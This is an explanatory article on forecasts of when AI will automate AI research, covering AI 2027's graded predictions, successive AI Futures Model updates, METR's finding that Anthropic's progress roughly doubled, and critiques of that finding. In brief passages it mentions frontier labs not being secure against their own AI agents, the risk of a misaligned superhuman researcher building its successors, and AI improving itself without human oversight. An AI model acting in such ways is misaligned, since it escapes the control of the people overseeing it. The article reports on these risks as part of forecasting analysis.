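The authors are right about the comparison, but there was a delay. Kokotajlo had written in November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. His own median for AGI had moved by two and a half years, so The Independent's figure of three years was close for him, though it was based on the wrong dates. The larger error was to present the change as a postponed prediction, since the authors had always given a wide range and most of the change in the model's forecast came from fixing the model's faults.

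### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the new model had too many parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, uses 8 instead of the new model's 33. Kwa objected mainly to the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considered time horizons too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and thought more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, could narrow the range.

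Kwa's model tracks the share of research work that AI can do and applies Amdahl's law to the rest, so research goes 1.33 times as fast when AI does a quarter of the work and twice as fast when it does half. Kwa put the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026. In the model, this share rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The model leaves out time horizons, never reaches full automation, and does not treat research taste separately.

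Even on these cautious assumptions, the median date for 99% automation was 2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This supports the early 2030s as a plausible date, but it is weak independent confirmation, because Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from parts of the AI Futures Model and took its inputs from other forecasts and from asking around. The model also cannot be checked against earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

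### Grading the scenario

In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first part of *AI 2027* with events. It gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging within categories and then across them gave about 65%. Averaging all the predictions directly, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered a worse measure, gave 75%.

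AI 2027 clearly succeeded in forecasting revenue. It predicted that OpenAI would make $18 billion a year, and the company reached about $20 billion. Computing power grew at mostly the predicted pace. As predicted, coding agents became useful at work while personal assistants struggled to find users. The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. AI 2027 expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

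How well the time-horizon forecast has held up depends on which curve is used for comparison. Progress in time horizons at 80% success ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph on the scenario's website.

AI's speedup of research had the lowest score, 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI sped up research in early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's starting value.

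In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so this grade and the earlier one cover different sets of predictions. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of how many people would consider AI important. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI companies and made a national push for chips, and neither had happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain is secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by then, but the authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure even against their own AI agents. The prediction that China would be six months behind was closer, as the best Chinese models were about four months behind on a combined benchmark score, and perhaps further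 in practice.

Kokotajlo also uses the grade as a forecast. In the scenario, automating coding takes about 21 months, from April 2025 to the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in chips and staff to slow. At 75% of the scenario's pace, coding would be automated by about mid-2027.

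This calculation stretches the whole scenario by one factor, including the part that the early grades do not test. *AI 2027* notes that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extrapolates straight-line trends, while later events depend on AI speeding up AI research. AI Futures Project thought the events of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. Good predictions of revenue and benchmarks for 2025 show that *AI 2027* extrapolated the trends fairly well. Those predictions would be about as accurate whether automation later multiplied the speed of research by 5 or by 250.

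People can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what will follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the startup Mechanize, who disagree about how much we can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards human-level AI. The speedup of research is the best early evidence about takeoff, and the scenario scored worst on it. But a revised starting point explains most of that score, so the score doesn't show that the speedup is growing slowly. The failed predictions about China and security matter more for the scenario's arms race than for the speed of its takeoff.

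### April 2026: the dates move earlier

Three months after the new model appeared, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

This time the forecasts changed mainly because of news about AI. METR's revised time-horizon measurements showed a faster trend, which new models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC needs, from three years to one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine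 months after its release. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work.

Lifland thought an AC would need a horizon of 125 years. He explained in the comments at AI Futures Project that Kokotajlo accepted a lower success rate and expected the relevant tasks to be shorter. Giving Kokotajlo's model Lifland's doubling time moved AC from June to October 2028, and adding the 125-year requirement moved it to December 2029. The 125-fold difference between their requirements amounts to seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. They take only 14 months in the model because it assumes that progress accelerates, so the delay would be longer if that assumption is wrong.

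### August 2026: extrapolating the speedup itself

By August the authors preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers. This let them rely less on time horizons. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. The simple version needs the current uplift, the time the remainder takes to double, and the uplift that corresponds to AC.

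Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for research labour as a whole.

In the Anthropic surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey followed an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and adjusting for how far the model was above the company's long-term trend gave 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. He estimated that uplift would be 20 at AC.

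When uplift goes from 2 to 20, uplift minus 1 rises from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, the doublings take 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The table shows how far other inputs move the date.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
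| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

This method is much less sensitive to its endpoint than the time-horizon method is. Raising the uplift at AC from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters more and is hard to measure. Switching from METR's lowest figure to the one from Anthropic's survey moves the date by more than two and a half years. The doubling time relies heavily on employees' impressions of their own work. A constant tendency to exaggerate would have little effect on the estimate, as Lifland and colleagues point out, but a growing one would make uplift appear to double faster than it does.

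In the full model, uplift accelerates as AC approaches, so its dates are earlier. The authors combined this method with one based on time horizons and a third that extrapolates the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo's inputs gave nearly the same date by all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The methods set the level of capability needed for AC differently, so their agreement is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because they share the model's assumptions about chips, staff and algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before choosing his.

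The model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI after someone finds a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. The higher estimate makes a fast takeoff more likely.

Kokotajlo's median for AC was now November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with an interval extending to 2070. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with them for the first time, had a median of January 2029. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were no closer after a year of shared evidence, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

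The table gives the two men's overall medians. The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. The earlier forecasts were unclear on this point. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are the January dates minus the reported year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
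| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

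## November 2026: the forecast returns to 2027, and the case against it

Less than three months after the August forecast, evidence from inside Anthropic moved the dates earlier again. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

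### METR's evidence

The public part of the case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

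The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos, but the internal models do not fit that pattern.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

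Outsiders cannot check the 80%, the most important number for the forecasts that followed. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In August, in the public version of a document, the company said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already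 crossed its early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### What a 1.7-fold speedup implies

The same day, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A pace of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is 0.72, which gives a pace of about 1.7. By their estimate, that pace put reality five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

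Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes far more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the difference in three steps, starting from a doubling of overall progress.

- Faster researchers improve the algorithms but not the supply of training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.
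- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling it therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold improvement, which takes four to nine times the labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that it may now have to be about 10.

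For a speedup of 1.7, the first two steps require algorithms to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast and researchers to get about four to six times as much done.

Kokotajlo's August inputs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* imply a much smaller speedup. They put coding uplift at about 2.5 by mid-November. Even if AI sped up all research labour by that much, overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast by Cotra's arithmetic. The model's full distribution for Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the team's forecasts, put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Other forecasts were also too low, including Ryan Greenblatt's of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

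### The forecast of November 10

All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all mental work (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The team says METR's report influenced it more than any other source. It published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that they would change the main conclusions.

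| Method | SAR arrives | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | METR's estimate and the existing model |
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | A simplified version of the same model |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI scores and assumptions about past uplift |
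| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone being enough to sustain an explosion |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own data |
| Extending self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Employees' estimates of their own speedup |

The earliest date comes from running the old model many times and discarding every run that does not match METR's estimate. The surviving runs are unusual. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the speedup came from something else, such as a temporary surge in chips for experiments, the surviving runs would overstate AI's research taste and give too early a date. The forecasters also tried requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May, which made the dates later because it implied that the speedup was growing more slowly than in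 most of the surviving runs.

The six methods in the table are less independent than they appear. The taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the full model, and most of the others draw on METR's report, Anthropic's data or self-reports from its staff. Davidson's model differs more in structure, but its date depends on assuming that a software explosion is possible, which is much of what is in dispute. A mistake about the cause of Anthropic's speedup could therefore shift several dates at once. The forecasters also concede that the self-reports may be too optimistic. On the other hand, several of the simple methods leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates too late.

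### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people were changing their forecasts too quickly.

One objection, about what happens after SAR, weakens the forecast for TED-AI but not the one for SAR. METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, not whether an automated researcher would soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. Many people who expect a slow transition think that gathering data in other fields will hold it up, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. The AI Futures Model nevertheless treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research.

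Tadepalli also proposes that growth in the computing power used for experiments caused much of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the power used for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company also has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for the extra experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

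A speedup from extra chips is harder to repeat than one from better AI, even if Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. A company can put a better model to work at once, but it cannot keep doubling its supply of chips relative to trend. If AI accounts for less than half of a twofold pace, it contributes a speedup of less than 1.5. That is much closer to what the August inputs implied and would justify a smaller change in the forecast. Tadepalli infers the extra experiment compute largely from Anthropic's incentives, and the redactions make the inference hard to check.

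The third objection is to the staff polls. Anthropic employees had used emoji reactions on Slack to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But Cotra noted that they fit a required uplift of about 10, and Tadepalli had explained most of the acceleration with a figure of 7.

Tadepalli later calculated that, with a speedup of 7, Anthropic would sooner lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. The 98% fits a rule under which staff who work seven times as fast are worth 7², or 49, times as many people, because adding people brings diminishing returns. Under that rule, the speedup would make up for losing all but one in 49 researchers, or 98% of them.

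When OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, a 40% loss of headcount corresponds to a speedup of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expected the true figure to be a little higher.

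The OpenAI question is better because it is about a trade-off instead of a feeling. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. But OpenAI's question compares new AI with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so it misses part of the total uplift. It also covers a different company.

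A small experiment found a figure between the two. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The task was narrow and easy to score, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary research. Like the OpenAI survey, the experiment measures only the gain over an earlier model.

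### Other explanations and a middle position

Another possibility is that Anthropic's acceleration happened once and will not compound. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short comments that was still growing in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the ECI trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach models to reason. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar amount in late 2025. Both trends were roughly straight before and after they steepened. On this reading, Anthropic got the same boost a year later.

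This explanation fits the public data well and doesn't require a large contribution from AI coding agents. It also matches METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025. METR's belief that AI drives most of the *current* acceleration is based largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so the public cannot tell how strongly it counts against a single boost. Further models will help show which explanation is right, because the pace would hold steady at its new level after a one-time boost but keep rising under a feedback loop.

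Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind had returned to the frontier with its Gemini 4 models, although its published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI uplift determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks many people reacted strongly to METR's report because they had ignored earlier signs. Six weeks before it, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. But Mowshowitz warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and says a plan is bad if it fails either when events come that soon or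 when they take longer.

### Pretraining loss and research taste

Later in November, OpenAI released data that might show acceleration at a second company. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then seven times as fast from February 2026 on, at about 0.156 a year.

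The break in the trend has an ordinary explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep drop partly reflects people's delayed work, followed by quick gains from computing power that the company could finally use.

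Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Broader capability indexes showed no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, an explanation that Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as a hypothesis. The loss data are therefore evidence of faster progress in one part of training, but they provide little evidence of how much of it AI caused.

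Evidence on research taste, the main skill an automated coder still lacks, is more directly relevant to SAR. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 experts direct research on eight open-ended AI problems. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in coding skill did not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

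This is strong evidence against the idea that taste will remain a human advantage for long. It is stronger evidence than the staff polls because it compares results instead of impressions. But eight set problems do not test the ability to decide which problems are worth years of work, which is also part of what the best human researcher at a leading company does.

### Whether to slow down

The AI Futures Project concludes that companies should urgently pause or slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would leave people in a very bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

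OpenAI, by contrast, has a public goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal in October 2025, he said the company might fail completely, but that the public should know about the attempt because its possible effects were so large. But OpenAI has not rejected slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss data to encourage shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

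Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a slower pace, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and published the company's loss curve. But a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to improve their models through reinforcement learning, because loss does not measure those gains. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. If chips for experiments drive much of the speedup, as Tadepalli's account suggests, rules that limit those chips would slow research more than rules that cover only large training runs.

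Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the new forecast. They put less weight on the date of any such system. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They therefore prioritise reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand harm. SAR could arrive in 2027 without contradicting their view. They disagree with the forecasters mainly about how quickly an automated researcher would transform the world outside the laboratory. If the forecasters are right about that, institutions would have only months to adapt.
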